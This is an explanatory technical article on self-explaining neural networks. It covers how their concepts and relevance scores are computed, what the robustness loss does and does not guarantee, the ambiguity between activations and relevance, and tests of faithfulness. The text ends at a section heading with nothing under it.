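# Self-explaining neural networks: are their concepts intelligible, and do their relevance scores respond to the input?

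## How a self-explaining network computes concepts and relevance scores

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) is a neural network, usually a classifier, that explains each prediction as part of making it. One part of the network turns the input (such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements) into a few numbers, each measuring how strongly some learned "concept" is present. Another part computes a weight for each concept. The network multiplies each concept's number by its weight and adds up the products to get its prediction. The concepts and their weights are the explanation. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the design.

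Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, computes them after training, typically by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola objected that such methods often give visibly different explanations for nearly identical inputs, even when the prediction stays the same. A SENN needs no separate method, because the weights it presents as an explanation are the ones it used to make the prediction. For the explanation to be good, people must also be able to tell what the concepts stand for, and the weights, which the network computes anew for each input, should depend on that input in an informative way.

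### From linear regression to a network

The design of a self-explaining network starts from linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀, where the x's are measured features and the θ's are fixed coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons for calling linear regression interpretable. Its features are observable quantities, such as blood pressure. The sign and size of each coefficient give the direction and strength of its feature's effect. The terms are added together, so a reader can work out the contribution of x₁ without knowing x₂.

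They are right to write only "arguably interpretable". Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, asks whether it is easy to see which terms of a regression have the largest effect, and proposes a plot to help. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, repeat Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with very many inputs is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network.

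To get from regression to a SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first let the coefficients depend on the input: f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a deep network computes the vector θ(x) and the constant θ₀ is omitted from the notation. On its own, this change removes everything that made regression interpretable. For any function F, setting θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and every other coefficient to zero reproduces F wherever x₁ is not zero, but the resulting "explanation" attributes the whole output to x₁.

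The central restriction of the design is therefore that the coefficients should barely change for inputs close to some x₀, so that the gradient of f (the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes) is about equal to θ(x₀). Around each input, the model then behaves like a linear regression with coefficients specific to that input, though over the whole input space it can be as nonlinear as needed to fit the data.

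Statisticians already had a version of this in the varying-coefficient models of Hastie and Tibshirani, where coefficients change smoothly with other variables, such as time. Marcinkevičs and Vogt point out that in a SENN the features themselves take the place of those other variables. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat SENN as the pioneering example of what they call generalized coefficient attribution, and note that later networks of this kind kept the framework but departed from its gradient-based restriction.

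The next change replaces the raw features. People do not recognise a handwritten 7 by the brightness of single pixels; they see strokes. So the model first computes a short vector h(x) and applies its coefficients to that:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The concept activation hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in x. The relevance score θᵢ(x) is the weight the network gives to concept i for this input. Their product is the contribution of concept i.

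There are several ways to choose h. Experts may supply it. For example, doctors looking for tumours already consider how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, and software can measure these properties. h can also add up chosen groups of inputs, or measure the distance from x to a stored reference case, so that a high activation means the input is unlike the reference. The network can also learn h, and this causes most of the problems. When the inputs are few and meaningful, h(x) = x is enough. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) uses h(x) = x for a controller that connects mobile devices to base stations. The controller's thirteen inputs, which include signal quality and the load on each station, already mean something to an engineer.

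Finally, a more general aggregation function g can replace the plain sum. The function must keep the effects of the concepts separate (it may not multiply two of them together, for instance) and preserve the sign and relative size of each. A weighted sum with positive weights qualifies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the plain sum in all their experiments.

### The three parts, on an image of a digit

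MNIST is a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. When a self-explaining neural network (SENN) classifies one of these images, two networks process it in parallel.

One part of the network is the concept encoder, h. In the 2018 experiments, it consists of two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a final layer with one output per concept. The paper's digit example uses five concepts, so the encoder outputs five numbers for each image.

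The other network, which the paper calls the parametrizer, outputs the relevance scores. Its input is the image, not the five activations. On MNIST it also has two convolutional layers, but its last layer has ten outputs per concept because each of the ten digits needs its own weighting of the concepts, so five concepts have fifty relevance scores. *C-SENN* (2022), which proposes a later variant of the model, writes these scores as a matrix with a row for each concept and a column for each class.

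Finally, the network adds up the five contributions for each digit, which gives ten class scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the explanation, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola focus mainly on the relevance scores for the predicted class.

Only this last step is open to inspection. The encoder that produces an activation of 0.9 and the parametrizer that produces a relevance score of 2.0 are as opaque as any other neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put most of the model's capacity into the parametrizer so that the model would stay powerful even with raw features as its concepts. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they gave the parametrizer five convolutional layers and the encoder two.

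### Reading an explanation

In a network with three concepts, the encoder might output h = (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for some image. The relevance scores might be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) for the class "7" and (−0.5, 1.5, 0.5) for the class "2", the only two classes considered here.

| Concept | Activation | Relevance for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Relevance for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
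| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Class score | | | 1.90 | | −0.10 |

Softmax over 1.9 and −0.1 gives "7" a probability of 0.88, and concept 1 accounts for nearly all of the score.

The relevance scores alone would mislead a reader about concept 2. For the class "2", concept 2 has the highest relevance score of the three, 1.5, but it is hardly present in the image, so it adds only 0.15, less than concept 3 adds with a score of 0.5. For the class "7", concept 2's score is twice the size of concept 3's, but its contribution is only half the size.

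The sign of a relevance score can also mislead, because an encoder's outputs can be negative unless its designer prevents it. If the activation of concept 2 were −0.1, a relevance score of −1.0 would contribute +0.1 to "7", and a reader who took the minus sign as evidence against a 7 would be wrong. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a walk-through by a member of a student team that rebuilt the model, notes in a footnote that it makes no sense to look only at the relevance scores, since the product of score and activation determines what a concept does to the prediction.

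The distinction holds for any linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An investor deciding where to put new money needs only the coefficients. If the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the final $115,000 came from, each coefficient must be multiplied by the amount invested. The first investment then accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000, although the second has the larger coefficient. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficient a local attribution and the product a global one. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same distinction and adds that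 the two kinds of attribution should not be compared with each other, because they capture different things.

Plain gradients, which many post-hoc methods display, are local. In a regression example from *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), gradient methods gave every feature with a linear effect a relevance close to one, so the scores did not show how each feature affected the individual prediction.

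A relevance score measures how the class score would change if slightly more of the concept were present, provided that the model is locally linear, while a contribution measures how much the concept raised or lowered the score for this input. Nowosadko and colleagues report both, calling them relevance scores and effect scores. To summarise the controller's behaviour over many decisions, they add a "sway score", which is a concept's contribution to the chosen option minus its largest contribution to any other option. In the digit example, the sway scores are 2.25, −0.25 and 0. Concept 3 raises the scores for "7" and "2" by the same 0.2, so it does not help decide between them, which a display of the winning class alone would not show.

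### Five conditions and a training loss

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reserve the term "self-explaining" for models that meet five conditions.

- P1: The aggregation function g is monotone and additively separable, which means that it is a sum of terms with one contribution in each. No two concepts interact inside it.
- P2: The output of g never falls when a contribution rises.
- P3: Relevance scores are stable relative to the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x in the neighbourhood.
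- P4: Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- P5: The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is then the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)), from which anyone can work out the contributions.

A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2. The paper gives no formula for P4 and P5, because the choice and number of concepts depend on the application. P3 resembles Lipschitz continuity, which caps how fast a function can change, but it limits change in the scores relative to change in the concepts rather than the pixels. The pixels only determine which inputs count as neighbours. An image near x₀ with exactly the same concept values must therefore get exactly the same relevance scores. The condition is local, with an L that may differ from place to place, because data in practice tend to lie on irregular surfaces within the input space, where one cap for all inputs could be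 too strict. Ordinary linear regression meets the stability condition trivially, and the paper also includes generalized linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers in the class of self-explaining models.

Training pursues these aims by minimising one quantity:

total loss = classification loss + λ · robustness loss + ξ · concept loss

The classification loss is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. It is the only term that rewards accuracy directly.

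The robustness loss stands in for P3. If the relevance scores were fixed numbers, f would depend on the image only through the concepts, and by the chain rule its gradient would be θᵀJₕ(x). Here Jₕ(x), the Jacobian of the encoder, is the table of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel. What Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want is for θ(x) to equal the derivative of f with respect to the concepts. That is hard to impose directly, so they penalise a mismatch one level down, at the pixels:

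robustness loss = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Software can compute both gradients by automatic differentiation. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post that proposes an extension of the model, explains that the penalty is large when the derivative of the whole network differs a lot from the derivative of the same network with its parametrizer held fixed. The parameter λ sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for stability, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty.

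The concept loss acts on the encoder. It needs a decoder, which is trained to reconstruct the input from the concept activations, and the loss grows with the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The decoder is used only in training. A sparsity penalty accompanies this loss and pushes most activations towards zero for any given input. The formula in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* shows only the reconstruction part, while the appendix calls ξ the sparsity strength and sets it to 0.00002. The paper resolves this by adding the two penalties together. All the parts train at once, so both the classification task and the decoder shape the concepts.

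### How a concept gets its meaning

The additive form makes it easy to break a prediction down by concept, but an activation of 0.9 on concept 1 explains nothing to a person who does not know what concept 1 represents. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call learning interpretable concepts an ill-defined problem and set only three minimal requirements for them.

Fidelity means that the concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input. The reconstruction penalty encourages this, since a decoder cannot reconstruct what the encoder has discarded. But reconstructing a digit also requires its slant and stroke thickness, which are mostly not needed to identify it. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* therefore objects that an encoder trained for reconstruction may fill its concepts with information irrelevant to the prediction, which the user must then filter out.

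Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts should suffice to represent an input. Sparsity only partly achieves this, because it limits how many concepts are active at once but not what each one covers. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* gives the example of a single concept that responds to both thickness and roundness. Sparsity therefore does not ensure disentanglement, in which each dimension of a representation captures one independent factor of variation.

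Grounding means that a person should understand the concept immediately. The training loss does not include a term for it. After the network is trained, its designers look for a way to show what each concept has become. The method in the 2018 paper is to run a sample of data through the encoder and, for each concept i, pick the few inputs with the highest hᵢ. The paper calls these top-activating examples prototypes, but elsewhere in the field a prototype is a reference case that a network learns in training and compares inputs with. The user sees the examples as a small grid of images beside the relevance scores and infers what the images have in common.

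In the paper's digit example, concept 3 strongly favours the predicted class for both images. Its grid consists mostly of 7's, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola read it as diagonal strokes, which the two images share. Concept 4, whose grid shows stylised 2's, favours the prediction for one image and counts against it for the other. The student walk-through describes concept 3 a little differently, as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke, and comments that such explanations "require some imagination". Nothing in the model can show which description is right, because a grid of 7's is equally good evidence for "diagonal stroke", "horizontal dash" and "looks like a 7".

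The same writer calls the choice of the highest activations arbitrary, since a grid of the lowest would suggest a different meaning for the same concept. A grid of images that all score near the maximum also does little to show what a middling activation looks like, such as the 0.4 for concept 3 in the worked example. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention two other ways to show a concept and leave both for later work. One is to construct an artificial input that makes hᵢ as large as possible while keeping the other activations low. The other is to display the filters that the encoder has learned.

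Researchers still interpret learned features through examples that activate them, and now often have a language model write the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests how much the outcome depends on the choice of examples. In one experiment, the same features are described and scored using four separate bodies of text, ranging from the kind of data the model trained on to computer code. In another, the text stays the same and only the random draw of activating examples changes. The paper's subtitle attributes most of the variance in the scores to such procedural choices. A SENN's concepts get their meaning from activating examples in much the same way, though the paper does not study SENNs.

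### Intelligibility, faithfulness and stability

For explanations as a whole, as distinct from concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three further standards.

Intelligibility, which they also call explicitness, means that a person can understand the explanation at once. They assessed it by inspecting examples such as the digits above and did not run a user study.

An explanation is faithful if the concepts it presents as relevant affect the network's prediction. The additive form allows a direct check, because setting a concept's relevance scores to zero removes only that concept. With an ordinary image classifier, one has to black out pixels, which creates an image unlike anything in the training data. In the worked example, removing concept 1 for both classes leaves scores of 0.10 for "7" and 0.35 for "2", and the probability of "7" drops from 0.88 to 0.44. Removing concept 2 raises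 it to 0.90. Removing concept 3 changes nothing, even though its relevance score is 0.5. The 2018 paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between relevance scores and these drops in probability, so it tests the relevance score rather than the contribution.

Stability is the degree to which similar inputs receive similar explanations. The paper measures this, too, on the relevance scores alone, by searching the neighbourhood of an input for the largest change in θ relative to the change in h. It reports that SENNs are much more stable than post-hoc methods by this measure.

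Stability is easy to confuse with input sensitivity, which is how much the relevance scores differ between inputs in general, including dissimilar ones. Suppose a second image, a clear 2, has activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), and the network gives it the same six relevance scores as before. The class scores are −0.5 for "7" and 1.5 for "2", so the network correctly chooses "2", again with a probability of 0.88. The contributions have changed a great deal, but only because the concept encoder produced different activations. A network that gave every image the same relevance scores would be a linear classifier on top of learned concepts. It would be perfectly stable and would incur no robustness loss, but its input sensitivity would be zero.

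## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee about relevance scores

The formal definition of a SENN allows a network to give every image the same relevance scores. The stability condition, P3, limits how much the relevance scores θ may change but does not require them to change. It requires θ to be what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call locally difference-bounded by the concept activations h, meaning that near each input, θ may change by at most some constant L times the change in h. A constant θ satisfies this condition with L = 0.

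How tightly the condition constrains the relevance scores θ(x) depends on the encoder h. When h(x) = x, it hardly constrains them, because any θ with continuous derivatives meets the condition for some L, and the definition lets L be as large as necessary. Even the useless solution θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁, which credits the whole output to one feature, meets the condition wherever F is smooth and x₁ is not zero.

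P3 is a strict condition when the concepts are learned. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the encoder outputs five activations, there are at least 779 independent directions in which the pixels can change without changing any activation, to first order. P3 requires that the relevance scores also not change, to first order, in those directions. Near x₀, the scores may depend on the image only through the five activations. But the parametrizer takes the image itself as input, and its architecture does not enforce this restriction, so only training can, through the robustness loss.

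### What the robustness loss penalises

The loss is easier to understand after one step of calculus. Since f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), the product rule gives

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x).

The first sum is θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), which is exactly what the robustness loss subtracts from the gradient. What remains is

robustness loss = ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖.

So the loss measures how fast the relevance scores change, with each score's change weighted by the activation of its concept. It is zero if θ is constant. If a concept has zero activation, its relevance score can change without adding to the loss. The weighted changes can also cancel each other, so the loss can be small even when the scores change quickly.

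Cancellation is easiest to see with redundant concepts. Suppose that concepts 1 and 2 have the same activation on every image. The network can then add any amount to θ₁ and subtract it from θ₂ without changing the prediction or the loss. The two scores could be 5 and −5 for one image and −5 and 5 for another, and the robustness loss could still be zero.

In a less contrived case, the class score is √(h₁² + h₂²) and each relevance score is the corresponding activation divided by the class score. The loss is then zero everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. The relevance scores still respond to the input, since they are (0.6, 0.8) for activations (3, 4) and (0.8, 0.6) for (4, 3). But doubling the activations from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the class score from 5 to 10 and leaves the relevance scores at (0.6, 0.8).

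This pattern holds whenever the loss is zero throughout a region and the concepts can vary independently there. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then implies that multiplying all the activations by the same factor multiplies the class score by that factor. Relevance scores can therefore depend on the relative strengths of the concepts, but not on their overall strength. If the region extends to the point where all activations are zero, and the class score has a derivative at that point, the class score must be linear in the concepts and the relevance scores constant.

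### Strong regularization

When λ is large, constant relevance scores are an easy way to lower the training loss. Whether training produces them depends on how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

With a learned encoder, constant relevance scores need not reduce accuracy. The last layer of an ordinary image classifier applies constant weights to learned features. Two concepts would in principle be enough to classify ten digits. A good enough encoder could assign each digit its own direction on a circle, and fixed weights pointing in those ten directions would pick out the right class.

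Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their network classified 99.11% of MNIST test images correctly without the robustness loss and 98.7% at λ = 1, the strongest setting they used. The difference is about 41 images in 10,000. This result is equally compatible with relevance scores that had become constant and with scores that still varied, because accuracy does not show how much the concepts and the relevance scores each contribute to the classification. Even a large λ does not force θ to be constant everywhere. The penalty applies only at the training images, so scores that are constant within separate clusters of images but differ between clusters can also incur no penalty.

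On tabular data with h(x) = x, there is no encoder to supply nonlinearity if θ is constant, so the SENN reduces to logistic regression, apart from the offset. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and the risk scores that a commercial tool assigned to them, the SENN reached 82.02% accuracy and logistic regression 78.54%. Letting the coefficients vary apparently added about 3.5 percentage points. A strong penalty should therefore make relevance scores nearly constant most easily where the concepts are learned.

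### The same predictions from different relevance scores

In the worked example, the network used the same six relevance scores for a 7 and a 2. It still distinguished the two images because the encoder gave them different activations.

Another network could do the opposite. Its activations would all be 1 for both images, and its parametrizer would output what used to be the contributions.

| Network | Image | Activations | Relevance for "7" | Relevance for "2" | Class scores ("7", "2") |
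|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relevance | 7 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 2.0, −1.0, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.9, −0.1 |
| Fixed relevance | 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.0, −1.0, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Fixed activations | 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.80, −0.10, 0.20 | −0.45, 0.15, 0.20 | 1.9, −0.1 |
| Fixed activations | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.20, −0.90, 0.20 | −0.05, 1.35, 0.20 | −0.5, 1.5 |

The class scores and contributions are all identical, but concept 1's relevance for "7" now falls from 1.80 to 0.20 between the images, and concept 2's relevance for "2" rises from 0.15 to 1.35. Anyone who looked only at relevance scores would call one network unresponsive and the other highly responsive. More generally, multiplying a concept's activation by any nonzero function of the image and dividing its relevance scores by the same function leaves every prediction unchanged. Predictions alone therefore cannot determine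 how each contribution is divided between the activation h and the relevance score θ.

The other training losses do distinguish between these two networks. With fixed relevance scores, the robustness loss is zero. With fixed activations, the encoder's Jacobian is zero, so the robustness loss equals the full gradient of the class score, which is large wherever the network responds to the image. The network with fixed activations also violates P3 for every L, because its relevance scores change while its concepts do not. Like the robustness loss, the reconstruction loss penalizes fixed activations but not fixed relevance scores. A decoder that always receives (1, 1, 1) can produce only one picture, whereas (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) allow it to draw two different digits.

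They also do little to help choose between concepts. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 in the network with fixed relevance scores are replaced with their sum and their difference. The activations become 1.0 and 0.8 for the 7, and 1.0 and −0.8 for the 2, and the relevance scores for "7" become 0.5 and 1.5. Every class score stays the same, but one concept in the explanation is now equally present in both images and the other changes sign. Any fixed, invertible mixture of the concepts leaves the robustness loss unchanged, and a flexible decoder can learn to undo the mixing. The sparsity penalty is lower for the original pair, whose activations are smaller in total, but the network can also lower it by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the relevance scores to match.

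*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a related problem in other models that learn concepts and then compute the label from them. In a "joint reasoning shortcut", wrong concepts and a wrong inference layer together produce correct labels. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training data include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can get all the training pairs right with wrong concepts and rules, and then fail on the missing combination. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which both the concepts and the inference layer can be identified, and finds that existing methods often fail to meet them in practice. A SENN has more freedom than a model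 with one learned inference layer, because it computes new weights for every input.

One way to reduce that freedom is to give the parametrizer different inputs from the features its coefficients multiply. Contextual explanation networks, which Marcinkevičs and Vogt discuss alongside SENNs, compute coefficients from context variables and apply them to separate attributes. If the attributes vary enough while the context stays the same, the slope of the output determines the coefficients, which rules out a solution like F(x)/x₁.

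### Does the ambiguity matter in trained networks?

Evidence from tabular models, where the features are fixed and only the coefficients are learned, is mixed. Richman and Wüthrich (2021) proposed *LocalGLMnet*, a network of the form β₀ + β(x)ᵀx, and noted that its coefficients are not fully identifiable. The network could, for example, learn x₂/x₁ as the coefficient of x₁, which would attribute an effect of x₂ to x₁. They saw no such problem in their tests. In one test, they simulated 100,000 training cases with eight features, only six of which affected the outcome. The fitted coefficient of x₁ stayed close to its true constant value of ½, and the coefficients of the two irrelevant features stayed close to zero.

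In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) found a failure in a network that generates a linear model for each case. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024) had presented this network in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* and promised "free-lunch explainability". The network has the same form as a SENN with h(x) = x, plus an intercept that also depends on the input.

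Their counterexample uses the target y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x = (2, 4), the correct weights of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do weights of 7 and 0. The robustness loss would penalize the second pair because it differs from the true gradient, (1, 3). The mismatch is (−6, 3), with a squared length of 45. Hammer and colleagues describe this squared mismatch as the ideal penalty, but they reject it because it is slow to compute and sensitive to small fluctuations in the network.

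They then trained the model on y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.0115, of which noise accounts for 0.0100. But at the one test case they inspected, the weights were −0.0046 and 0.0090, while the true local effects were 0.667 and 0.905. The intercept supplied almost the whole prediction. Anyone who read the weights as an explanation would conclude that neither feature mattered.

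Hammer and colleagues blame the model's L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. Their numerical example does not quite show this, because weights of 7 and 0 incur a larger penalty than 1 and 3, but weights of 0 and 3.5 also produce 14 and incur a smaller penalty than either. For a given output, the penalty is always smallest when all the weight is on the input that is largest in absolute value, and the intercept acts like an input whose value is 1. In the inspected case the features were only −0.10 and −0.33, so relying on the intercept gave the smallest penalty. LocalGLMnet has a constant intercept, which prevents this and may be part of why Richman and Wüthrich saw no collapse. The failure also depended on the architecture. When a different network generated the weights, they were 0.49 and 0.70, which is too low but not meaningless.

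As a remedy, Hammer and colleagues propose applying the linear model generated for one case to artificial cases nearby and penalising any difference from the network's actual predictions there. This brought the weights to 0.656 and 0.913. Constant weights would incur no penalty here either, but they cannot fit x₁x₂ unless an encoder learns the product as a concept. This network had no encoder, so its weights had to vary for its predictions to be accurate.

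### Measuring input sensitivity

Richman and Wüthrich use two measures that apply directly to relevance scores. One is the standard deviation of a coefficient across inputs. In their simulation it is 0.046 for a feature known to be irrelevant, and they use this value to judge how much fluctuation around zero is noise. The other is the gradient of a coefficient with respect to each feature. If the gradient is near zero for every feature and every case, the coefficient is nearly constant. If one feature's coefficient changes with another feature, the two features interact.

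To tell whether a classifier's relevance scores respond to the input, it is important to compare the scores for the same class on different images. In the network with fixed relevance scores, an explanation of the predicted class alone would show (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) for the 7 and (−0.5, 1.5, 0.5) for the 2. These scores differ only because the predicted class changed, and each class has its own column in a constant table.

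The variance of each θᵢ for a fixed output class avoids this mistake. For example, concept 1's relevance for "7" has a standard deviation of 0 across the two images in one network and 0.8 in the other. With many images, the variance splits into a part within each digit and a part between the averages for different digits. If nearly all of it lies between digits, the network in effect has one fixed set of relevance scores per digit, and a reader can learn little from them about why one 7 differs from another. The variance also depends on scale. Halving all the activations and doubling the relevance scores quadruples it, so it needs to be compared with the average size of the scores.

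Another test is to replace θ(x) with its average over all images and see how much accuracy drops. The network with fixed relevance scores loses no accuracy. In the network with fixed activations, the averages are (1.00, −0.50, 0.20) for "7" and (−0.25, 0.75, 0.20) for "2". Both add up to 0.70, so the network can no longer tell the two images apart. Averaging the activations instead doesn't affect the network with fixed activations, but it produces the same tie at 0.70 in the network with fixed relevance scores. Running both tests would show how much a trained SENN relies on its relevance scores and how much on its activations to tell inputs apart. The COMPAS comparison with logistic regression is similar, but the constant model was trained from scratch, which gave it a chance to compensate.

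### What additive contributions cannot express

Even if the split between h and θ were settled, a sum of contributions might be the wrong kind of explanation for some functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for what it calls self-attributing networks, which compute each concept from a specified subset of the input features. In a per-feature network, every subset contains a single feature.

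One way to test the contributions assigned to features is to delete or insert them. Setting some features to zero should lower the true function's output by the sum of their contributions, and adding features to an empty input should raise it by the sum of their contributions. The total error is the sum of the discrepancies between the actual and expected changes over every possible subset of features.

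The simplest hard case is a function that equals 1 when two binary features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from (1, 1), deleting either feature or both lowers the output by 1. To match these drops exactly, the two contributions would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1. No choice of contributions gets the total deletion error below 1.

You et al. extend this to products of d features, and prove a similar result about insertion for sums of two overlapping products. They write the search for the contributions with the least error as a linear program, so any feasible solution to its dual gives a lower bound on that error. They solved these programs for up to 20 features. The error totals fit an exponential curve over that range, but it is a conjecture that they keep growing exponentially with more features.

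In the curve fitted for deletion, the total error grows by a factor of 1.94 with each added feature, but the number of subsets doubles, so the average error slowly falls. At 20 features, the curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over 1,048,576 subsets, or 0.18 per deletion. For insertion, the fitted total at 20 features is only about 200.

These errors do not measure predictive accuracy either. You et al. prove that for a single product, contributions of zero give a total insertion error of at most 1, yet a network with those contributions would output 0 where the right answer is 1. A per-feature network whose θ depends on the whole input can produce any output, for example by setting θ₁ to F(x)/x₁ and the other scores to zero. Their conclusion that per-feature networks are "fundamentally incapable" of modelling high-dimensional data is therefore too strong for SENNs, though it holds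 for models in which each contribution depends only on its own feature. For a SENN on raw features, the theorems limit how well the contributions can predict the effect of every deletion or insertion.

Assigning contributions to groups of features removes the limit. In the two-feature example, a single group containing both features, with a contribution of 1, has no deletion error because deleting either feature removes the group's contribution. You et al. prove that for any polynomial whose terms fall into m groups of features, m groups are enough for zero deletion and insertion error. However, the groups must match the terms, and the explanation does not show what happens inside a group. For a product of all d features, for example, the only group is the entire input.

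Their Sum-of-Parts model learns its groups with an attention module, which selects several groups for each input, each containing the top 20% of features by that group's own scores. An existing, frozen network makes a prediction from each group alone. A second module then gives most groups a weight of zero and adds up the weighted predictions of the rest. Freezing the network also limits the ambiguity between h and θ, since training cannot rescale the group predictions to compensate for different weights. In the 2018 image models, every concept can draw on every pixel, so each concept's group is the whole image. The per-feature bounds do not apply to these models, and the theorem about groups does not guarantee that a person could understand their concepts.

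## Numerical tests of faithfulness and stability

Before testing the explanations, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola checked that self-explaining networks still predict well. The MNIST network behind their digit explanations classified 99.03% of test images correctly, compared with 99.11% without the robustness loss and 98.7% at its strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.56%. They describe this as on par with regularized models of the same size, though larger networks were already far more accurate. They call accuracy competitive on the UCI datasets, a public collection of mostly small tables, but give no figures.

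On COMPAS, the SENN scored 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%, but both were tested on cleaned data. Some defendants in COMPAS have identical features but different labels, so no model can classify all of them correctly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed a case if at least 80% of the cases identical to it had a different label. This makes the task easier for both models, and a flexible model may gain more from it than logistic regression.

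The submitted version of the paper had even fewer figures. NeurIPS 2018 accepted the paper and made its reviews public. All three referees asked for better evidence of accuracy, and one noted that an error rate somewhere below 3% was not competitive for MNIST.

### Deleting concepts to test faithfulness

The faithfulness score is the correlation between a network's relevance scores and the drops in probability when each concept is removed in turn. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured it on UCI datasets for LIME, SHAP and SENNs with raw features as concepts, and on MNIST for a SENN with learned concepts. They plot the correlations but don't give summary numbers.

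For the 7 in the worked example, the test gives these numbers:

| Concept | Relevance for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Drop in probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The drops have a correlation of 0.89 with the relevance scores and 0.99 with the contributions. Both correlations are for the same network, which used every number in the table's middle columns to make its prediction. The first is lower only because a relevance score leaves out how much of the concept is present.

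Negative activations can distort the faithfulness score more. If every activation were −1, the concept with the highest relevance for a class would lower that class's score the most, and removing it would raise the score. The network could then get a negative faithfulness score even though it uses its relevance scores exactly as stated. This could matter for the UCI datasets, where the features serve as the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled each feature to a mean of zero, so every feature that varies is negative for some cases.

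Using contributions would fix this, but it would also make the test almost impossible for a SENN to fail. Removing concept i lowers the class score before the softmax by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), because that term is dropped from the sum. This holds for any SENN, trained or not. LIME and SHAP have no such guarantee, since they describe a model from outside. A high correlation for a SENN therefore confirms only that the network is additive, which is already known from its design.

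A more demanding version of the test removes the feature from the input and lets the model recompute everything. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Local Explanation*, ran it on a model that, like a SENN, multiplies each feature by a weight that depends on the input. The weights come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar values, instead of a neural network. They correlated the changes in prediction with the features' contributions. On six datasets, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.97 for their model. For explanations of an ordinary Gaussian process regression of similar accuracy, they were between 0.65 and 0.93 with SHAP and between 0.38 and 0.84 with LIME.

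Yoshikawa and Iwata say they got this result because removing a feature subtracts its contribution directly from the prediction. If removal did nothing else, the correlation would be exactly 1. It is lower, presumably because the model also assigns different weights to the altered input. The recomputed test therefore measures whether a feature's contribution predicts what the model does when the feature itself changes, which zeroing a coefficient cannot measure.

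### Was the stability comparison even?

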